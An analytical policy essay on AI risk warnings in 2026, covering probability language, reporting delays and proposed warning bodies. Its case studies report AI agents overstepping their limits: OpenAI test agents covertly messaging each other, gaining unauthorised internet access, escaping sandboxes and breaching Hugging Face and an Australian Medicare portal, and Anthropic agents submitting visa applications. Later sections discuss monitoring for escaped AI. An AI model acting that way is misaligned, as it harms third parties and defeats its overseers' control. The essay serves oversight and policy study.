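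In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the scientists and gave the official a two-year suspended sentence, which Italy's highest court upheld. The prosecution concerned what the public had heard about the risk, although many people remember the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. An honest message would have been that a large earthquake remained unlikely, that the tremors made it somewhat more likely than usual, and that people should keep taking their usual precautions.

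Kent noticed that an analyst who thinks an important event has a 30% chance may correctly call it "improbable", and the reader may then forget about it. An AI institute could similarly mislead readers by writing that it has "no evidence" of a danger it has barely tested for. Reassurance is a judgement too, so it needs a probability and a level of confidence as much as a warning does.

### Objections and replies

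Nobody has a base rate for an AI catastrophe, so critics can object that any probability would be a guess. Experts can respond by giving a range. Suppose they put the chance of a serious loss of control within two years at 2% to 20%. If the thresholds are 1% for extra testing and 25% for halting a project, as in the earlier example, the government should do the testing but not halt the project, wherever in the range the true probability lies. The range would leave the decision open only for precautions with thresholds between 2% and 20%, and the government would then know where better evidence was worth paying for. If experts can't give even a wide range, they can follow Kent and call the danger "possible", with no adjective, to show that the government should plan for it.

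A related objection is that experts disagree too much to produce one estimate. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision, since the estimates of 20% and 8% for very rapid AI progress would both justify a precaution that is worth taking at 5%. When the disagreement is wide, an average can hide it. If half of a panel says 2% and the other half says 40%, the average is 21%, which no one on the panel believes. The panel should publish both figures and explain why the two halves disagree. ODNI likewise requires agencies to tell policymakers about significant differences between their judgements.

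Bengio might also fear that asking for probabilities would break the agreement among scientists that gives his report its authority. The IPCC's experience suggests a way to avoid this. In 2021 governments approved a summary that gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The summary marked the higher figure as low confidence. Its authors had to agree only that readers should know about that figure, not that it was likely. The safety report could include unlikely outcomes in the same way, since its rules already let dissenting advisers add a note.

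Politics is a harder problem. An official who dislikes an estimate of 30% may press for 10%, and a precise figure is easier to attack than a vague phrase. Scoring estimates afterwards helps with this. A common method, the Brier score, gives a penalty of

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an analyst believes that the chance is 30%. If she says so, her average penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% to please the official, it rises to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Over many forecasts, analysts who shade their estimates in either direction score worse than honest ones with the same knowledge.

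Warning bodies can be scored on their forecasts of smaller events that come before a catastrophe, such as an open-weight model matching a given cyber result within six months, but not on forecasts of catastrophes that nobody has yet seen. A good record on the smaller events justifies limited trust in a body's forecasts of catastrophes, because these may depend on different causes.

### Temperament, procedure and politics

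The examples so far involve three kinds of reticence, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Reticence of temperament comes from scientists' own values, since they tend to find it more embarrassing to announce something false than to miss something true. Brysse and colleagues point to geologists' long resistance to the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, which seemed too dramatic even though no industry or political party had a stake in the question. The best remedy is to make estimation a normal part of the job. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and UK AISI could adopt the same rule and score the resulting estimates.

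Procedural rules can silence a group even when all its members are willing to speak. The IPCC had to rely on published, reviewed work, and some research on ice sheets missed its deadline. Within a few years, individual scientists had published estimates of sea-level rise of up to 2 metres. The safety report had a similar cut-off in December 2025. One remedy is to collect each expert's estimate privately before the group discussion, then publish the spread. At a climate conference in the late 1980s, scientists told a reporter that most of them would have agreed in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun, although they were reluctant to say so openly.

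Another remedy is to keep the consensus report as it is and add a faster one. Hansen thought reticence was fine for the IPCC, because its care made governments trust it. He wanted a separate panel of leading scientists to hear the evidence and promptly publish a report in plain language. For AI, the yearly safety report could remain cautious if a smaller group gave estimates between editions.

Political reticence comes from fear of what officials, funders or the press will do. Analysts need protection from that pressure more than training in probability. The American centre's staff, for example, reportedly stopped publishing their assessments because White House officials told them to. The British standards in PHIA (2025) require assessments to be free from political influence, and the American intelligence agencies have an ombudsman to whom analysts can complain in confidence if they think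 someone has distorted their work. Neither arrangement is known to cover the AI institutes.

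## Whether warnings came in time in 2026

Analysts who are free to state an estimate can still publish it too late, partly because of how often their organisation publishes and partly because of how soon it learns of a danger. In 2026, warnings that a danger was growing usually came early enough to be useful, but warnings of particular attacks mostly reached the people at risk after the attacks had begun.

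### How much changes between reports

The calculation for the International AI Safety Report applies to any regular publication. A danger that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>c/d</sup> between issues *c* months apart. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reports and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. If the evidence is already *g* months old at publication, the danger will have grown by a factor of 2<sup>(c + g)/d</sup> since that evidence was gathered by the time the next issue appears.

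| Body and product | Wait between issues | Age of evidence at publication | Growth at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incidents monitor | 1 day | Up to 4 days | 1.03 |
| Epoch AI, short studies | About 5 days | Varies | At least 1.03 |
| METR, time horizons | Up to 7 weeks in early 2026 | 25 days (median) | 1.5 |
| UK AISI, cyber evaluations | Up to about 2 months | At least 25 days for GPT-6 Astra | 1.7 |
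| US centre, reports on particular systems | At least 5 months from June 2026 | Unknown | At least 2.4 |
| UN panel, yearly report | 10 months to the second | Unknown | At least 5.7 |
| International AI Safety Report | 10 months by early December 2026 | 2 months | 8 |
| UK AISI, Trends Report | 12 months so far | Unknown | At least 8 |
| AI Index | 12 months | At least 3 months | At least 13 |

The last column assumes that each body tracks something that doubles every four months. The OECD's monitor counts news stories, so it could miss such growth entirely even though it updates daily. The UK's DSIT said in December 2025 that the Trends Report was "becoming a regular publication", but no second edition is known a year later.

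The fastest products in the table mostly provide counts and measurements, while the bodies that assess the overall danger take close to a year. UK AISI's evaluations are the main exception. The UN panel's September brief shows that a slow body can publish outside its regular schedule.

A new danger can appear at any point in a reporting cycle of *c* months, so on average it appears *c*/2 months before the next cut-off date. Publication follows *g* months later, making the average delay *c*/2 + *g* months. For a yearly report whose evidence is two months old at publication, that is eight months. Open-weight models may catch up with the leading ones in only four to seven months, so the typical warning in such a report would come after the capability had spread. Publishing every four months would cut the average delay to four months.

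### How to date a warning

These averages give little information about particular events. For each of the year's best-known cases, it helps to establish when someone first had a sign of the danger, who that was, who told whom, and when the event happened. The lead time is the number of days from the warning to the event, and is negative if the warning came afterwards.

A warning can be general, reporting that a kind of danger is growing, or specific, identifying a particular system, flaw or attack. A publication can be early as a general warning and late as a specific one, so lead time needs to be measured separately for each.

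### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI published its findings six days later. The announcement harmed nobody, because Anthropic kept the model from the public. The institute's lead time is therefore better measured against the date when attackers could get an equally capable model. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind, that date fell between August and November.

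Organisations that followed AISI's advice in April probably had several months to improve their security. AISI expected other developers to produce models with similar abilities, so the advice did not depend on Mythos Preview becoming available. The advice was one of the year's most timely public warnings, although Anthropic had spoken first.

Wider confirmation took longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence, came out on 11 June, 65 days after the announcement. By then, sceptics were arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic had also released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, so a minister who waited for the review would have been reading about the previous model.

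### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people inside the company had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
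- On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal system. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The breach began on 11 July, about 46, 14 and 6 days after these signs. Different people knew about them, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. OpenAI already had the evidence but failed to understand it and pass it on. Nobody needed to predict which company the agents would attack, because the warning had to reach whoever at OpenAI could stop the tests. Stopping them would have been a minor setback compared with a breach of another company.

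On 6 July, before the breach, OpenAI warned one outsider, the maker of the compromised software, about a flaw. That warning could help the maker repair its product, but it did not alert Hugging Face that agents had escaped their restrictions.

Hugging Face found and contained the attack itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were the attackers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a lead time of minus nine days, and told the public on 21 July.

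A legal reporting deadline would have helped only if it was short. If OpenAI had been required to report what it found on 5 July, New York's coming 72-hour limit would have expired on 8 July, three days before the breach, while California's 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, after the breach.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case is the break-in at an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It happened on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces how the news passed from one office to the next, using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November.

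| Stage | Date (Australian time) | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 92 |
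| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which helps explain the first 54 days of the delay. The company's further wait of at least 29 days before telling Australia is harder to explain. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The email offered a briefing and said that an OpenAI model had found the flaw, but neither the wording nor the address made it easy to recognise as urgent.

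Australia's AI Safety Institute had no part in the first response and heard about the incident only after a representative of the responsible minister suggested telling it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The official handling the response had sensibly concentrated on checking and repairing the system, but the institute was best placed to ask whether other agents were doing the same thing.

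The warning came 83 days after the break-in. But the flaw stayed open until 15 September, so an email in August could still have warned the government in time to stop another intruder. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's own systems had not detected the first intruder, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why.

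The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The same delays would have mattered far more if medical records had been stolen.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and UK AISI warned of two different dangers from GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, Reuters reported OpenAI's notice that the unreleased model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September, and confirmed the rating the same day. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

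UK AISI tested the model before release, as Help Net Security notes, but published its findings on attacks the model might carry out without permission on 28 September, 25 days after release. OpenAI may have received them earlier, since the institute normally shares results with developers. If so, the company best able to fix the problem was warned in time, and only the public report was late. Earlier publication could still have helped businesses that gave the new model access to their systems in September.

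OpenAI also clarified its safety claims after release. On 9 September it expanded the discussion of limitations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. That caveat would have been more useful six days earlier, when customers were first deciding how far to trust the model.

In December the institute was late again. It published its Zero Energy results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released and 89 days after GPT-6 Astra was. Part of this delay was unavoidable, because the institute needed five months to build the test. The cyber agency's accompanying warning also came the week after an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. TRT Haber reported that millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of the department's online services on the fifth day. The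 government had not said who was behind the attack.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of the world's websites use the programming language PHP. Its security team had known since at least 2024 about weaknesses that could let attackers take over a web server. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the team saw no practical way to exploit the weaknesses, so work stalled. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026).

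In early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found a way to exploit the flaws, partly with the help of AI. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that OpenAI and another security company, Wiz, later found the flaws independently. The researchers warned the programmers who could write a fix and kept the flaws secret while the programmers worked on it. This gave the programmers about eleven weeks, but the secrecy left website owners unable to prepare.

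Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon as dating the first known attempt to exploit the PHP flaws to 17 October, four days before the public announcement. Nobody has explained how the attacker learned of them. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had defences working about nine hours before the announcement. Warning one such company privately can protect many sites whose owners have not been warned.

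On 21 October the programmers released the fix, and cyber agencies around the world told organisations to install it or take their sites offline. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) describes similar advice from American, Japanese, European and Chinese authorities. The warning was unusually clear because it named the flaw and gave a precaution that anyone running a website could take. But attackers read it too, and Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the first 45 minutes and millions by that night.

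The warning reached website owners four days after the first attempted attack and less than an hour before the mass attacks. For many owners, it still came before any successful break-in. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful break-ins by 24 October. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution.

### General and specific warnings

UK AISI published its faster cyber trend on 13 May, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). As a general warning, it came before all three of the year's attacks described above:

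| Attack | Lead time of the May findings | First specific warning to those at risk | Its lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | 37 days | OpenAI's email, 10 September | −83 days |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 59 days | OpenAI's message, 20 July | −9 days |
| PHP flaws, first known attempt 17 October | 157 days | Public announcement, 21 October | −4 days |

The first column of lead times makes the institute's warnings look somewhat better than they were, because its May findings covered what models could do when someone directed them to attack, while the agents at Hugging Face and Medicare acted without instructions. But the institute had reached its faster estimate in February, and publishing it then would have given Australia about four months' warning.

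Australia received an especially direct general warning. On 25 May, 25 days before the break-in, its technology minister signed the agreement with Britain on sharing information about AI. DSIT cited the institute's latest cyber research as evidence of the urgency. But the minister could not have learned from that research that an old statistics website needed checking.

General warnings mainly justify cheap precautions. Suppose a serious breach would cost a hospital 20, and a general warning raises its estimate of the chance from 1% to 2%. The most it should pay to prevent the breach rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which might cover faster software updates. If the hospital then hears that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its website, its estimate might rise to 50%. It should be willing to pay up to 10, for instance by closing the site for a day.

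A general warning can also prompt people to review old decisions. A Wiz researcher said the PHP weaknesses had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use them, "at least, not a human one". That assumption became doubtful once AI could carry out long attacks. The May findings therefore gave security teams a good reason to re-examine flaws they had set aside. The British cyber agency made the same point in its December advice on old risk assessments, but that was almost six weeks after the PHP announcement.

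OpenAI (2026) used UK AISI's work in this way only after the breach of Hugging Face. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI cited the institute's tests of long cyber-attacks and concluded from the incident that the abilities tested also applied in the real world. If OpenAI had drawn that conclusion before it restarted its evaluations on 7 July, it might have isolated its agents better.

### Who spoke first

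Developers were the first to warn about Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI was also the first to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on its own systems. In the PHP case, researchers told the programmers privately, and reports of the flaws were spreading on social media before the official announcement. Neither government institutes nor the press gave the first warning in any of the five cases, although UK AISI added independent evidence about both models.

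This order mostly reflects who had the evidence, since developers see their models long before outsiders do and victims can see attacks on their own networks. When agents misbehaved in UK AISI's own tests in late July, the institute published an account in August, much faster than OpenAI reported the Medicare incident.

### Limits of the exercise

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July are easy to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but outsiders do not know how many similar alerts came to nothing. If staff had seen only two such alerts in a year, ignoring one was a serious mistake, but stopping a test for every alert would have been a much bigger burden if there had been two hundred. False alarms are a weaker excuse for the response to the 5 July discovery, because responders had by then confirmed a serious compromise.

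The dates also leave out most private warnings. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, according to The Indian Express, so ministers may have known of some dangers weeks before the public did. Of the five cases, only the Medicare case has much private government correspondence that outsiders can read, and it shows that officials heard about the danger late.

Three attacks are also a very small sample. None was preceded by a known, specific warning to those at risk, but at the 95% confidence level, the true share of such attacks that people are warned about in time could still be as high as 63%. That figure assumes a random sample, but these three attacks became famous because something went wrong.

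An attack that a timely warning prevented would probably not have made the news. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. If the initiative stopped a serious attack in the summer, there may be no public evidence of it, and the sceptics who called the announcement exaggerated would seem to have been right.

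## Who receives a warning and who must respond

OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in reached the right agency, but not a person who expected such a message and had the authority to act on it.

Sending a warning to more people can make a response less likely. Suppose several officials receive the same warning, and any one of them can deal with it at a personal cost *c*, in time and trouble. Each of them values the result at *b*. A lone official acts whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but officials in a group may each leave the job to the others. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If *n* officials all reason alike and decide separately, each is undecided when the chance that none of the others will act equals *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is then

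(c/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>

With *c*/*b* at 0.2, the chance that no one acts is 4% for two officials and 13% for five, and it approaches 20% as the group grows. Officials who talk to each other can agree on who will act, but a warning addressed to "policymakers" goes to people who may never meet.

### The British route

UK AISI's testers report to its directors, who can take a finding to senior Cabinet Office officials, AI minister Kanishka Narayan or the prime minister. No known rule obliged Andy Burnham to respond to the directors' November letter, and a less interested prime minister could have left it unanswered.

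Britain also has a general warning body, the Joint Intelligence Committee in the Cabinet Office, which is much older than frontier AI. It brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from other departments. One of its long-standing tasks is to give ministers early warning of threats to British interests. Ministers on the National Security Council can then decide what to do.

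UK AISI has been in the same department as the Committee since July. The Committee could restate the institute's findings in the terms of the probability yardstick and send them to ministers who already read its papers. Much of the Committee's work is secret, so it may already do this, but no published rule requires the institute to send the Committee anything.

The AI Taskforce, also at the centre of government, is a less suitable recipient. Its stated purpose is to help Britain benefit from AI, and it has no known role in handling warnings. If it became the prime minister's main source of advice on AI, bad news would have to pass through officials whose success depends on wider use of AI.

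### Too many American recipients

Formally, the US centre reports through the head of NIST to the Secretary of Commerce, who can go to the President, but its staff also report informally to the White House. The National Security Agency (NSA) has had an AI Security Center since 2023, mainly to protect AI systems from attack. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA to work jointly on the secure deployment of frontier models, in consultation with White House officials.

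*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell who receives a worrying result or what that person must do with it.

Reports of software flaws have the clearest route to people who can act on them. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a system through which open-source software groups and infrastructure companies receive reports of flaws and repair them. A Treasury office also shares information about cyber threats with banks and coordinates responses to incidents, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Other kinds of findings have no such route in either country.

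| Finding | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A model can break into ordinary networks | The cyber agency advises organisations | CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and Gold Eagle |
| A model can help an amateur make a weapon | Ministers, who can ask the developer to wait | White House officials, by no published route |
| Agents escape from a test | The National Agentic Security Unit, once it exists | The US centre and the NSA, if the company chooses to report |
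| AI research is speeding up across the industry | The prime minister, if the institute's directors write to him | No named recipient |

The later rows concern dangers that hospitals and banks can do little about. Only developers and governments can take the main precautions, and British ministers have no legal power to halt a deployment.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, that could bring some order to the American system. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade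 Commission (FTC).

Under its charter, which The Wall Street Journal described before the Force's first meeting, the Force must review the risks of AI and how companies report hacks and breaches to the government. It must then recommend a stronger federal response under existing powers. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expected industry to remain the main manager of risk. The Force will also examine what Congress could do, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

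The Force formally adopted the charter on 15 October, which started its 120 days (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it has until 12 February 2027. It set up three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Michael leads the reporting and response committee, which is to design ways for AI companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

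The Force also commissioned a risk report from the President's science advisers, led by the investor David Sacks. It will cover cyber security, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A general duty to report such cases would probably need an act of Congress. For now the Force relies on pressure, and its leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification".

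So far the Force is a policy task force that may leave a warning system in place. It reports to the right person, because the President can act on almost any warning it gives him. But it has no known staff of warning analysts, no published trigger and no duty to report again after its 120 days. Kupor has described its work as less about assessing frontier capabilities than about setting standards under existing law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*.

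The planned reporting system also seems to cover mainly things that have already gone wrong. If a company found that a new model could design a dangerous virus, but nobody had misused it, the finding might or might not count as one of the "other issues". The committee could settle this by listing dangerous capabilities among the things companies must report. The charter allows the Force to continue beyond 120 days or to hand its functions to an agency, so the reporting system could last longer than the group that designed it.

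### Critics and defenders

Kupor defends the Force as a way to keep companies responsible without slowing them down. He wants companies to test their products and report problems to the government, and officials to be able to check those reports. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he argues that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. If he is right, an American pause would avert only part of the loss, so justifying one would require a higher probability of harm. The argument is much weaker against precautions that take little time or money, such as better isolation of agents during tests.

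Clayton's two jobs are both an advantage and a problem. As intelligence director, he can see secret evidence about foreign AI and is the President's principal intelligence adviser. But he now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). An intelligence chief should report bad news whatever the policy is, while the head of the Force has to help keep America ahead. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". He might find it awkward to deliver a warning that supported a pause.

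Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, another member, has criticised AI leaders' warnings of existential risk as alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. A sceptical member can improve a warning by questioning it. But if most members already think such warnings are exaggerated, they may not believe one even when a good reporting system delivers it.

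Other critics doubt that the Force has the right tools. Legal experts told reporters that product liability and anti-hacking laws were not written with AI models in mind. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let companies create a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. If companies reported dangers to that organisation first, their competitors might learn of a danger before the President did. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, think the debate between safety and innovation is unlikely to be settled, and want the Force to prepare in case other safeguards fail.

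The Force is not known to have published a report or a reporting procedure by early December. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November to coordinate prosecutions and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Lau and colleagues report that House members formed a caucus that will assess AI failures and inform Congress's response. The task force and the caucus both respond to harm or wrongdoing, and neither is known to have a duty to warn the President of a danger.

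### Three proposals for a warning system

Researchers proposed more complete arrangements in 2026. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) calls for companies and governments to file their emergency plans in advance. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes watching public sources for signs that AI systems have escaped human control. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the rules that regulators wrote for banks after the 2008 crisis.

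| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha, March | A threshold that each organisation sets for itself | The organisation that filed the plan | The actions in its plan | Comparisons with nuclear safety, epidemics and infrastructure |
| Bollinger and colleagues, June | Suspicious behaviour or network traffic | An international monitor independent of developers | A warning to policymakers, researchers and the public | A literature review and 14 interviews |
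| Mehta, July | A report from a tester or company, or a rising risk score | A government coordinator | Agreed emergency measures and stricter controls | Comparison with bank regulation; no tests |

Mehta's first layer extends an earlier proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, in which "finders" report dangers to a coordinator, who alerts "defenders". Finders would include company testers, outside researchers and government institutes. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports, and the US centre would assess them. Four groups of defenders would handle cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would keep written plans for steps such as cutting off a model's access, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council.

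The coordinator could notice patterns that no single company can see. Hiscott and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. If both companies had reported the first signs promptly, a coordinator might have recognised a shared problem. But Mehta's scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, and neither the bureau nor the centre has the power to demand such reports.

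The second layer gives each model a score for the damage it could do if it went wrong:

exposure = C × A × R

A model's exposure is *C* × *A* × *R*, where *C* is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* are each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's leading systems. If *A* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.5, the exposure is 40% of *C*. A high score would bring stricter network isolation, slower release and more independent audits. A model that testers had barely examined would also face stricter controls. An hour of testing through the public interface might count for only a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals.

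The score has two weaknesses. A model in a sealed test environment has almost no reach, so its score is close to zero. OpenAI believed the agents that attacked Hugging Face were isolated, and they might have scored low until they escaped. Mehta would reduce this problem by setting a minimum reach for very capable models. The relative scale is harder to defend. If a competitor builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, an older model's *A* falls by half, although the model is no less dangerous.

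Mehta concedes that the numbers could create false assurance and proposes exercises that would measure how quickly people assess a report and act on it. Until someone runs those exercises, the reporting system is easier to justify than the scores, because it can help even if nobody can calculate exposure accurately.

Bollinger and colleagues identify 12 kinds of traces that an out-of-control AI system might leave, a source of evidence that does not depend on developers' goodwill. For example, users may post conversations in which a model deceives them, or an agent may do far more than its task requires. An agent that relies on a frontier model must also send requests to one of a few cloud providers, where unusual traffic might reveal it.

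Monitors have difficulty getting access to data. The researchers argue that monitors can begin without help from companies, but they rate the chance of spotting unexpected connections as low unless regulators provide data, and they acknowledge that many of the most useful traces are private. Rare events are also hard to detect without many false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations show a real loss of control, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms and 95 correct ones. Someone would have to sort through all these alarms before calling a minister.

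The researchers had not tested their framework on real incidents, because in June they knew of no confirmed loss of control. The Hugging Face breach came less than three weeks later. A useful next step would be to check which of the 12 traces were publicly visible before that attack. If none were, the method may still work for agents that businesses already use, which the researchers consider the more urgent case.

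Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. The organisations that receive warnings, namely AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies, would each file a plan stating what they would do in each scenario, at what threshold and with what resources. A hospital group, for example, might promise to disconnect certain systems within a day if the cyber agency reported that criminals had a model able to break into them. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act first.

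Organisations that filed good plans with the registry would gain access to public computing power or government contracts, while those that ignored their own triggers might forfeit a bond. Companies would have reason to file vague plans or set thresholds they never expected to reach, and Mengesha admits that some might promise actions they could not carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. No one has piloted the registry, but Mengesha cites climate experiments that support one of its assumptions. In those experiments, cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the dangerous threshold lay.

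Mehta's defenders would also have written plans before a warning arrived, but the registry would collect plans from many more of the organisations that have to respond, including cloud providers and infrastructure operators. A minister who had filed a plan could still decide not to follow it, but would have to explain why the original reasons for it no longer applied.

### Who should have the duty?

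Governments could give the duty to an existing institute, create a separate office or continue to rely on many independent watchers.

UK AISI is the quickest choice in Britain because it already has testers, models to test and a route to the prime minister. But if it had a duty to warn, developers might give it less access and be less candid with it, even if the warnings were private.

A duty to reply, which would require a minister to answer the institute within a week, would give companies little extra reason to hide a model. Britain could therefore introduce this duty first and see how it affects access before adding a duty to warn. A duty to reply would not help if the institute stayed silent, though the directors' November letter suggests that silence is not the main problem there.

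The US centre is a weaker candidate because White House officials have reportedly stopped its assessments and it has had no permanent head for months. A separate office could avoid these weaknesses if Congress gave its head a fixed term and the right to see other agencies' evidence. It would not need laboratories, since the Strategic Warning Staff's ten analysts relied on evidence from other agencies.

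Washington already has at least half a dozen bodies with a role in AI security, and a new office could duplicate their work and compete for the same experts. It would also add one more official who might leave a decision to somebody else, unless the law made the office alone responsible for taking warnings to the President. Politics is the more serious danger, because from January a Republican President will face a Democratic Congress, and each side could use the office's warnings against the other. Sending the same confidential judgement to the President and to senior members of both parties in Congress would make it harder for either side to suppress or distort the warning.

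Many independent watchers are less likely to miss a danger than one. If each of five has a 40% chance of noticing it, and they work independently, the chance that at least one will notice is

1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup> ≈ 92%

The real figure is lower because METR, Epoch AI and the government institutes use some of the same tests and depend on the same few companies for access. If they relied on exactly the same evidence, five watchers would be no better than one. Even with this overlap, they can correct each other's mistakes, and a White House official can't silence all of them.

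A monitoring body that notices a danger may assume that somebody else has told the government, and officials may assume that another department is dealing with it. Governments can fix this without getting rid of any monitoring bodies by making one official responsible for collecting their findings and judging whether they amount to a warning. In Britain that could be the head of UK AISI, working with the Joint Intelligence Committee. In the United States, a small office created by law looks safer for this role than the present centre.

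A British minister with a duty to respond would still have limited means of doing so, because most companies that build frontier models are American. If the best precaution were to delay a model, the minister would need the company's agreement or help from the US government. Britain could arrange in advance whom to call there and what to ask for, as Mengesha's registry would require.
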